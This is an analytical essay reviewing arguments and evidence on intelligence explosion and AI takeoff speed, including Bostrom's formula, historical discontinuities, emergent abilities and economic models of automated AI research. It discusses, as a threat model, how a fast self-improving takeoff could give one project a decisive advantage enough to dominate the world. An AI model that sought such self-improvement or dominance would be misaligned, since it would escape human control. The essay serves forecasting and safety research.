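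The model gives industry a late date because it treats the change from farming to industry as long and gradual. Farming replaced foraging quite sharply because the two competed for land and labour, whereas industry and farming complemented each other. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and he took this as a point partway through the transition to a six-year doubling time.

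Hanson got the last row by assuming that the next speed-up would resemble earlier ones. The growth rate rose about 246-fold from foraging to farming and about 144-fold from farming to industry. A similar rise would shorten the doubling time from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson suggested that machine intelligence of at least human level could trigger it. Econlib (2008) quotes his explanation that growth slows as innovators exhaust the easy ideas, but speeds up because a larger economy can explore more innovations.

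An economy could double every two weeks without one project taking it over. Suppose a new kind of business starts with a millionth of world output and doubles every two weeks. It needs 20 doublings, or 40 weeks, to grow as large as the rest of the economy was at the start. In that time suppliers and investors can join in and competitors can copy it, so many firms share the growth. But if nobody could copy the business for 40 weeks, the same growth rate would amount to a takeover. The historical growth record may therefore support Hanson's view of how fast growth could become, but his view that it would not be concentrated in one project needs separate evidence that know-how spreads between firms.

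The historical record is weak evidence even about speed, because the estimate relies on very few transitions and on rough guesses about prehistoric populations. In Hanson's simpler model, which adds up four exponential curves, the same method gives a next doubling time of from about 18 days to four years. It is also unclear whether history contains separate growth modes. *A note on historical economic growth* points out that continuous acceleration could produce the same broad pattern. A single accelerating curve fitted Hanson's data much worse, but his preferred model has eight adjustable parameters, several more than such a curve needs.

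His model places the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2020 and implies growth of about 5.5% a year at that point, but the world economy has been growing at roughly 3%.

Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that Hanson's forecast did not depend on what the next big invention was. He thought that a succession of drugs, each adding five IQ points, could plausibly shorten the doubling time to seven years, while self-improving AI would have a vastly larger effect. He argued that a forecast of one month for both had to be too fast for the drugs and too slow for the AI. Hanson answered that his figure was an average over inventions he could not foresee. He gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

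### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

The 2008 debate moved quickly to the speed and location of an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers went back to Good's original argument and set out what it needs. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

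1. Unless a defeater intervenes, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
4. So, barring defeaters, AI++ will arrive within a few centuries.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

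Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, human engineers should be able to do so faster. For the second premise, he argued that people will probably build AI by a method they can extend. For example, programmers can improve a program, and researchers can improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer. Emulation is an exception, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. But emulated researchers could help find a method that can be extended.

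The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th generation passes a hundred times the starting level. If the gains keep halving instead, intelligence soon levels off, a possibility that Good's argument also left open.

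Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he thought the thesis had some plausibility. He wrote that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. This example falls short of supporting the thesis, which is about designers who produce better designers, because Turing designed a machine that was not a better designer than he was. The philosopher David Thorstad later disputed the thesis at length in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

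The 49 generations could take a year or a thousand years. Chalmers got from "eventually" to "soon after" by also assuming that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the human brain. As with Solomonoff's chips, faster thinking doesn't shorten steps that have to wait for a factory.

He also showed that the argument does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. It requires an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. If the link is weak, programming skill could explode while the ability to make peace, for example, barely improved.

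His defeaters are either situational, such as wars, accidents and shortages of energy or money, or motivational, where people or machines do not want to take the next step or actively prevent others from taking it. He thought the motivational kind was the most likely reason for an intelligence explosion not to happen. When he raised the possibility of prevention at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not try it, for fear that a foreign power would get there first.

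Chalmers's conclusion is compatible with both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's positions on almost everything they disagreed about. AI++ could emerge in one laboratory or across a whole economy, and his argument allows decades for each step after the first.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report that closes Hanson and Yudkowsky's book. His central question was now about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking each investment produces when a mind uses its thinking to create larger, faster or better-designed minds. Suppose an AI spends four weeks finding an improvement. The process is speeding up if the improved system finds the next one of equal size in three weeks, and slowing down if it takes five.

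He examined several kinds of evidence, including human evolution, the steady improvement of computer chips and the progress of chess programs, and each is hard to interpret. Large brains use a lot of energy, so they must have brought enough reproductive advantage to make up for it. But in a contest for mates or status, a slightly cleverer individual can have many more offspring, so the advantage doesn't show how much better the thinking was. The evidence from chips is just as ambiguous, because engineers designed them with ever faster computers while the industry also spent more and more on research.

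Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down curves relating investment to improvement and state which ones the historical record rules out. This was an advance on the 2008 debate, in which he had declined to make quantitative predictions and Hanson had complained that he could not find the core of the argument. But Yudkowsky did not supply a curve that fitted the evidence, so his confidence in a fast, local explosion still rested on judgement.

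### Bostrom's rate of improvement and three speeds of takeoff

Nick Bostrom gave the question a simple form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, whether from the project, the outside world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so it is high when a lot of effort yields little progress. Bostrom used "crossover" for the point after which the system's own work drives most of its improvement.

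Suppose that after crossover the system does all the work of improving itself, and that its optimisation power equals its intelligence, I, which starts at 1. If recalcitrance stays constant at 1 and time is measured in years, then dI/dt = I ÷ 1 = I. Intelligence then grows exponentially, doubling about every eight months, and reaches 2.7 after one year and 148 after five.

Suppose instead that recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, so that a system twice as capable is twice as hard to improve. Then dI/dt = I ÷ I = 1. Intelligence reaches 2 after one year and only 6 after five, by which time its growth rate has dropped from 100% a year to 17%. The machine does all of its own research in both cases, but only the first resembles an explosion. A finite-time singularity would require recalcitrance to fall as the system improved.

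Bostrom saw several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around the human level. A project might be held back for years by one missing insight, then leap forward once somebody finds it. The system might need far less computing power than is already available, and it could quickly absorb knowledge that people had already written down. These are reasonable possibilities, but the book offers no way to measure recalcitrance in advance. One can only calculate it afterwards from the effort and the progress, so the relation between the three fits any history by itself.

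He defined takeoff speeds by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence:

| Takeoff | Time it takes | Likely position of rival projects |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | The leader probably finishes before anyone else starts |
| Moderate | Months or years | One project or several may be in takeoff at once |
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Several projects probably advance together |

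Bostrom thought a slow takeoff unlikely. The speed of takeoff matters to the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky because it affects whether rivals can catch up. If the leading project is six months ahead, its rivals have no time to catch up during a three-day takeoff, but the same lead is less than 2% of a thirty-year takeoff. A fast takeoff could therefore give one project what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world.

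### How AI companies later built their systems

The systems that AI companies sell in 2026 are large neural networks, which learn from enormous quantities of text and other data. Yudkowsky had dismissed this approach. He recalled answering "emphatically not" when someone asked whether he used neural networks. He also listed several ways people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence. One was to buy a supercomputer with the brain's processing power and run the best neural network software on it, which is fairly close to what the companies did. He has since acknowledged that this kind of AI became general faster and earlier than his 2008 position implied.

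Hanson was right that an AI would have to inherit a vast amount of human knowledge, but wrong about how. He dismissed the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by "feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture" as "pure fantasy". Modern systems get most of their knowledge in roughly this way, and hand-entered facts like those in Cyc play little part. But the raw data is mostly human writing, so these systems still start from the accumulated work of a large community.

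None of the four gave enough weight to the cost of computing power. Yudkowsky suspected that a well-designed mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer. That may still be true, but it was a poor guide to how the first capable systems would be built. Chalmers thought software was a much bigger bottleneck than hardware. He was right that learning methods could be extended, but each extension has meant buying far more computing power. Bostrom's relation can count such spending as part of optimisation power, though his fastest scenarios assume that the system needs little additional hardware.

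Hanson's view of how know-how would be shared held up better than Yudkowsky's. Companies converged on similar designs, many of which their researchers had published, and researchers moved from one company to another. In 2026 several companies have systems of comparable ability, as one would expect if ideas leak. Yudkowsky was partly right about the barriers to sharing, since each company still mostly trains its own model and cannot simply insert what a rival's model has learned. He had also remarked that cheap computing would make it easier to share the data and repeat the learning, but he did not foresee that repeating it would be enough to keep rivals close.

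Yudkowsky was closer to right about how general AI systems would be. He argued that a machine able to do biology research would need abilities that also let it learn many other jobs, and he doubted that the economy would consist of narrow specialists, as he took Hanson to expect. Each of today's leading models uses a single network to write software, translate and prove theorems. Hanson's guess that brain emulations would come first has also done badly, as nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

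AI progress up to the mid-2020s counts somewhat against Yudkowsky, because it looked much like a path he had thought unlikely. In 2008 he described programmers with only partial understanding pushing an AI smoothly up to average human ability, without the AI improving itself, and said this would count against him to some degree. He more firmly ruled out a smooth rise well past the smartest humans without an intelligence explosion. That prediction remains untested while AI systems still depend on people for parts of their own development.

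The leading AI companies have stayed close while each generation of models took months to build and people did much of the work, but this does not guarantee a close race later. If a self-sustaining loop of AI improving AI ever cut the build time to days, a lead of a few weeks could matter far more than it does now.

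## 2015 to 2024: testing the claim of sudden jumps

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about sudden jumps mostly from analogies with brains, cities and nuclear reactions. From 2015 researchers collected evidence. The AI Impacts project searched the history of technology to see how often progress had jumped ahead of its trend. A few years later the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on figures for world economic output.

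### How to measure a jump

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years it puts a technology ahead of schedule, based on the technology's earlier rate of progress. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year, until a new invention took it to 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so this is a discontinuity of 95 years.

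The researchers counted discontinuities of ten years or more and called those of at least a hundred years large. Because some earlier trends were too short or erratic for a departure from them to mean much, they also judged whether each jump clearly broke with the earlier trend, and called it robust if it did.

The size of a jump depends on the past trend it is measured against. The Great Eastern, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If British warships are assumed to have grown steadily, it was about 400 years early. But *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) points out that the warships had been growing along a curve close to a finite-time singularity, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. On that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. Ships did not keep following the curve, and by many measures nobody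 built a larger one for about forty years.

So a trend can pass this test for smoothness and still be explosive. If self-improvement made AI capability grow steadily faster, forecasters who had fitted the right curve would find no discontinuity.

### What AI Impacts found

The researchers first collected inventions that looked like jumps, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. Discover reported that they offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. They then looked for quantities with usable historical data and found 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, book production and the strength of chess programs.

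| Size of jump | Trends with at least one, out of 38 | Events that caused them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 20 | 63 |
| 100 years or more | 15 | 29 |
| 100 years or more, and robust | 12 | 10 |

Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic of the ten events in the last row. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. They drew on a source of energy that physicists had only recently discovered, and they needed a minimum mass of material to work. Yet AI Impacts found no clear jump in the explosive power that a given sum of money could buy.

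The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner. AI Impacts estimated that, for military cargo, the jump was equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate. Aeroplanes had improved gradually. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, could fly at about 30 miles an hour, which would have put it only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes couldn't cross the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles, so sixteen years of improvement in speed entered the transatlantic record all at once.

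The team found large, robust jumps in 32% of the trends it examined. AI Impacts treats that share as a loose upper bound for similar technologies, because the team went looking for jumps, which makes its figures overstate how common they are. On average, such jumps produced about 14% of all progress in these trends. Grace concluded that they were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

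Jumps were also more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. Those 16 trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, against 0.7 for the other 22. A designer who cares only about size can build an extremely large ship, such as the Great Eastern, but that ship ran at a loss for years. Similarly, AI systems' scores on one narrow test could jump while their overall usefulness rose smoothly.

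Grace also noticed that progress sped up or slowed down sharply in 15 of the trends, and that in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For instance, the highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. After a jump in 1987 equal to 140 years of progress at that rate, it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking, but it suggests that a jump can be the start of a faster trend.

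Neither of the two AI trends in the study contained a jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. Chess programs improved so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point only four years ahead of the trend stood out to Grace. The other trend, in image recognition, had only two years of earlier data. The history of ordinary technology is also an imperfect guide to self-improving technology, because inventions such as aeroplanes do not design their successors.

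### Christiano's case for a continuous takeoff

Christiano argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. The worse version will be easier to build and almost as useful, so it will already have changed the world by the time the better one arrives. The same applies to self-improvement, because before an AI that is very good at AI research arrives, a somewhat worse one will already have been speeding that research up. He thought most technologies had developed this way, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

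He called this a slow takeoff, which he defined as one where world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, output doubles over eight years before it doubles within two.

"Slow" is misleading here. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy, at its recent 3%, takes about 23 years to double. Christiano was predicting the fastest growth in history, followed by even faster growth. A LessWrong post titled *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* adds that a smooth takeoff might well finish sooner than an abrupt one, because useful AI would start helping with the work earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a forecast of this kind by the researcher Tom Davidson. He expected the share of human work AI could do, weighted by economic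 value, to rise from 20% to 100% in about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked the general form of Christiano's rule against estimates of past world output. It found that the industrial revolution did not break the rule, but that two earlier periods apparently did. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, though it had never before doubled in four thousand years or less. It also doubled between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, and the sparse records show no earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or less.

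This record supports Christiano less than it first appears to. Both sides expect advanced AI to bring a change on the scale of farming or industry, and one of the two exceptions coincides with the start of farming. Of those two transitions, farming was a break and industry was gradual, which is much the same contrast Hanson drew between his growth modes.

The case against Christiano is that a small improvement can make a large difference when it crosses a threshold. Human brains are larger than chimpanzee brains but built on much the same plan, and only humans have been to the Moon. Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for skill at science or technology, so a small change in the brain could bring a large gain in an ability that selection had not favored. AI companies, by contrast, try to make every model useful. This reply is good where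 developers know which ability they need and can measure it, but weaker if the decisive ability is one they haven't thought to test, or one that is useless until it is nearly complete.

Transatlantic flight shows that such thresholds exist, though they need not be surprising. An unpowered missile has to leave at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any aeroplane of the 1950s flew. Rocket speeds were rising more quickly than aeroplane speeds, and Grace points out that someone watching both trends could have predicted that the record would jump as soon as a rocket could cross.

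Christiano's test also measures output, which can grow slowly while capability rises quickly. Suppose that AI and people can do all the same work, so that total output is the sum of what each produces, and that people's output grows 3% a year. If AI's output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of world output begins when AI produces about as much as people do. World output will already have slightly more than doubled over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI's output grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only about an eighth as much as people. World output will have grown by only about a quarter over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI improved at a steady rate throughout.

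The tripling case comes from a comment, apparently by Christiano, on the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. He had originally given a fast takeoff, by his own test, a 30% chance. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* put his view at about one in three after he debated Yudkowsky in 2021. In the comment he raised his estimate to between 40% and 50%, but almost all of that probability was on outcomes close to the boundary, and he gave the most abrupt scenarios less than 10%. He also thought the answer could depend on how one values AI research against other work. The two sides were closer than the words "fast" and "slow" suggest. The test remains open because world output has not yet doubled within four years or within one.

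### Abilities that appear suddenly in language models

As developers give a language model more parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), more text and more computing power, its average error in predicting the next word falls smoothly. Jason Wei and colleagues showed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that scores on particular tasks can jump instead. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. For example, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, but the score rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters.

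Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method often creates the jump. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model scores only if it gets all ten right. If the steps are independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of completing the task is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the tenth power.

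| Model, from smallest to largest | Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.1% |
| B | 60% | 0.6% |
| C | 70% | 2.8% |
| D | 80% | 10.7% |
| E | 90% | 34.9% |
| F | 99% | 90.4% |

The middle column rises by nine or ten points from each model to the next. The last column gains less than 11 points from A to D and almost 80 from D to F. A short test exaggerates the effect further. On a hundred such tasks, model B will more likely than not complete none and so look as incapable as A.

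Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic to give partial credit for answers that were nearly right, and the sudden rise became smooth. They found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, one that requires an exact match and one that credits only the top choice in a multiple-choice question. They also made ordinary image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing similarly strict scores.

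This showed that a better measurement would have made many of the jumps predictable, but the jumps still matter. The success rate on whole jobs does rise suddenly, as the speed of crossing the Atlantic did. A company that wants a ten-step job done without supervision has little use for model C, which finishes it about once in 35 attempts, but could rely on model F for many purposes.

Wei and colleagues had already discussed scoring as a possible explanation but considered it incomplete. Later work supports them in part. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues' *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their error in predicting text instead of by their size. On some tests, performance stayed at the level of guessing until that error fell below a threshold, and then improved, even with scores that change gradually with a model's confidence.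 In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave smaller models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier. This sometimes let them predict an ability in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

Some thresholds therefore seem to be real, and researchers can predict some of them. They are weak evidence for a sudden takeoff, because the graphs plot ability against scale, not time. If developers increase scale gradually, an ability that appears over a tenfold increase in computing power may take a year or more to arrive. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that emergence occurs but finds no argument that it makes superintelligence seriously probable. He allows that one or more leaps *could* go that far, but a leap in arithmetic gives little reason to expect it.

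### Chollet and the surroundings of intelligence

Others doubted the idea of a mind that makes itself more intelligent. François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, argued in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence depends on the body, surroundings and culture in which it develops. A clever child raised in the wild, for example, does not become a scientist. He also argued that people with exceptionally high IQs rarely gain great power, and he took this as a sign that circumstances limit people more than their intelligence does. He added that no person has ever designed a greater intelligence alone, and that civilisation has improved its own tools for thousands of years without an explosion.

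*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), by Yudkowsky, disputes Chollet's argument that general intelligence does not exist. Chollet had cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world contains patterns, which most of those possible problems lack. A rule that always gives a coin a 73% chance of landing heads works for only one kind of coin, but a rule that learns from earlier flips works for any biased coin. After 150 heads and 75 tails, for example, it will estimate the chance of heads at about two-thirds. The learning rule is more general, even though it can't predict a fair coin any better than guessing.

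He also thought that differences between people reveal little about what is possible, because all human brains share nearly the same design. Even the cleverest chimpanzee cannot build a rocket, but humans can. His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and in three days surpassed what human players had learned over centuries.

This is a strong reply to the claim that a mind cannot get ahead of the culture around it. But Go is an unusually favourable case. Its rules fully describe the game, so the program could quickly try out millions of moves inside a computer. A system designing a drug or a new chip has to wait for real-world tests to show whether the drug works or the chip can be manufactured.

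Yudkowsky accepted that such limits exist. He guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but could do no new physical experiments, progress might be fifty times as fast. So he and Chollet disagreed mainly about how tight the limits are, and neither had measured them. The software founder Flo Crivello took a position between them in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. He agreed that circumstances determine most of what a person can achieve, but argued that talent is what is scarce at the frontier of knowledge, and that a capable AI could be copied a million times.

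Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gave Chollet's objection a more precise form. In his model, a researcher repeatedly chooses an idea and tests it. Intelligence, β, is the chance of picking the best idea deliberately, and otherwise the researcher picks at random. If a fraction r of the available ideas would help, the chance that a given test succeeds is:

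β + (1 − β) × r

If one idea in ten would help, an ordinary researcher (β = 0.1) succeeds in 19% of tests and a superhuman one (β = 0.9) in 91%, so the superhuman researcher makes progress 4.8 times as fast. This advantage never exceeds nine times (0.9 ÷ 0.1), however rare good ideas are. The time each test takes matters far more. In Luuk's simulations, even a researcher who always chose good ideas needed 902 units of time when tests were physical and slow, but 9.4 when they were digital and a hundred times faster.

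These results follow largely from the model's assumptions, including that intelligence improves only the choice of ideas. A real researcher might also design a quicker test, run several at once or replace an experiment with a calculation. Luuk regards purely digital work as the main exception to his argument. Much AI research is digital, so a fast feedback loop is more plausible there than in medicine or manufacturing, although large training runs still take time.

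### Drexler's research system without a central agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, disputed the idea that advances in AI would come from one self-improving machine. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, he described AI as a growing collection of services. One system might search for better network designs, another might prepare data, and others might write code or test the results. Together they could produce, for example, a better translation program, which would not need to understand its own code or have the goal of improving itself.

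Drexler considered automating AI research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. But he rejected the assumption, made by most writers since Good, that such an explosion needs a single agent with its own goals. If he is right, people could have the benefits of rapidly improving AI without handing control to one superhuman mind.

Gwern Branwen had already made the main counter-argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A system that can choose its own actions can also decide what data to collect, what to compute and which experiment to try next. It should therefore learn faster and earn more than one that acts only on instructions, so competition would push companies towards agents even if simpler tools were safer.

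The way companies build AI in 2026 partly supports each view. Teams of people develop new models using many copies of AI systems and a lot of ordinary software, and no single program rewrites itself. But the same general-purpose model often does most of the jobs that Drexler gave to separate services, and companies increasingly sell it as an agent. Drexler's picture also doesn't settle the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky about a single project, because a research system can consist of thousands of parts and still belong to one company, which could keep the gains to itself.

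### Thorstad and the growth assumptions

Thorstad's objection applies equally to a single agent and to a research system. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. He considers this claim extraordinary, so it needs strong evidence, and he thinks its supporters have offered very little.

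Early growth is a poor guide to later growth. For example, a 1960 model extended the accelerating growth of the time and reached an infinite world population in 2026, but there are now a little over eight billion people.

Thorstad argues that research slows for similar reasons. Scientists make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty new drug approvals in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. A single bottleneck is also enough to slow growth. Large increases in computing have also brought modest gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

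He applies the same reasoning to Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person. That example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, so it is no evidence of whether the gains would continue through many rounds of self-improvement.

Thorstad notes that exponential increases in computing have produced only linear gains in performance, measured in Elo. But Elo is logarithmic, so this result depends on the choice of scale. This is a problem for Thorstad's argument, and also for predictions that intelligence will grow a thousandfold.

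*Rebooting the Singularity*, by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, replies to the recent criticism. It distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one and argues that the weak one is much easier to defend but nearly as worrying for safety. The distinction is a reasonable answer to the demand for extraordinary evidence. If AI became ten times as capable in two years and then levelled off, Thorstad could say that no singularity had occurred, but governments would have had only two years to adapt. The paper also defends the strong version, with evidence of how fast machine learning has improved.

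Critics questioned the assumption that doubling computing power would be equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. Copies of one AI share the same training and blind spots, so the thousandth copy may add little. Kirk-Giannini answered with an imaginary researcher called Ava. A company that keeps hiring eventually has to settle for weaker candidates, but every copy of Ava would be as good as the first and could learn a new speciality. Both points are plausible, and how much an extra copy adds probably depends on whether the work needs more labour or a wider range of ideas.

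Thorstad's own evidence shows that diminishing returns do not necessarily slow progress. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years because companies put far more money and people into the work. He thinks such increases cannot continue, since money and people are limited. Supporters of the Singularity argument expect AI to supply the extra researchers.

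## 2017 to 2026: when AI that does AI research would speed itself up

Thorstad and his critics disagreed about whether a growing supply of AI researchers could make up for ideas getting harder to find. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones had published an equation for weighing these two effects, to explain why a large rise in the number of scientists had not sped up economic growth. From 2017 he and other economists applied this kind of model to AI.

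### Jones's equation, with AI as the researchers

Jones's equation for the growth of technology is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ sets how productive each of them is. In work on AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for crowding. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate, so doubling their number less than doubles the pace. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the percentage growth rate that the same researchers can achieve falls by about 30% each time A doubles.

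Whenever β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers achieves a smaller percentage improvement each year, so steady growth needs more and more researchers. For most of history, better technology helped supply them by feeding a larger population. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the past million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, as one would expect from this feedback loop. The loop weakened when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI might restore it, since a company can copy software far faster than a population can grow.

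Suppose AI can do the research as well as people can, and ignore the people who remain. The amount of research labour is then the computing power available, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the AI, so L = C × A. Solomonoff made much the same move in 1985. Jones's equation becomes:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

With computing power held constant, growth is faster than exponential if the exponent of A is above 1. This requires λ to exceed β, meaning that the extra researchers speed up research more than the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down.

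Writers on this subject use the letter r for two different quantities. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, r is the exponent, 1 + λ − β. In much of the work on software, r is the ratio λ ÷ β. Both equal 1 at the threshold, but they can differ widely elsewhere. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.2, the exponent is 1.4 and the ratio is 3.

The table shows how long efficiency takes to double in three cases, if the first doubling takes six months. That is a little faster than the recent pace of roughly tripling each year.

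| Time needed, in months | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | Constant pace (λ = β) | λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fifth doubling | 4.5 | 6 | 10.4 |
| Tenth doubling | 3.2 | 6 | 20.9 |
| All ten doublings | 45 | 60 | 121 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. In the first column, the equation reaches infinity after about 90 months, yet most of the ten doublings take more than four months each. In the last column, the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, and progress slows.

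Progress can still be very fast in a loop that slows down. The table leaves out the initial gain in research labour from switching to AI researchers. Suppose the switch immediately multiplies that labour by ten. With λ at 0.6, every time in the table becomes about four times shorter. The ten doublings in the last column then take about 30 months, half as long as at the constant pace, and even the tenth takes only a little over five months. Whether progress keeps speeding up depends on whether λ exceeds β, but its speed during the first few years also depends on how much labour AI adds at the start.

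### Falling research productivity, and estimates for software

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared progress with research effort in industries from farming to computer chips. In each, progress per researcher fell over time. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

Thorstad used their figures for chips as evidence against an explosion, but falling productivity only shows that β is above zero. The test is whether β is larger than λ, and for chips it was much smaller. If technology grows at a steady rate, the growth in research effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ ÷ β equals the number of times technology doubled divided by the number of times research effort doubled. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled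 about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings, so the ratio is about five.

This means that if machines had been able to do all of the research, and nothing else had held them up, the growing difficulty of finding ideas would not have stopped the acceleration. The second condition is hard to meet in an industry that has to build factories. Nor were chips about to set off an explosion, since a better chip did not design its successor.

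For AI software the ratio is much closer to 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded from historical evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that, once AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues note that, according to the historical estimates for software, progress would slow down without that feedback if the group of human researchers stayed the same size.

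In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated the returns to research on computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Much of the probability in their estimates was above 1, but the ranges were wide and included values below 1. They also pointed out that data on research inputs and outputs are poor.

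Estimates of recent progress differ enough on their own to put the ratio on either side of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that efficiency at the first stage of training improved by a factor of 1.5 a year in small models and 2.5 in the largest. Estimates for the whole process of making a model include factors of 3.5 and 10 a year. If research effort triples each year, these figures give ratios from 0.4 to 2.1.

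The λ estimated from human researchers may also be too high for AI, if copies of one model share the same blind spots. But a company could use efficiency gains to make each AI researcher faster instead of running more of them, which would avoid the diminishing returns from adding researchers in parallel.

### Tasks that only people can do

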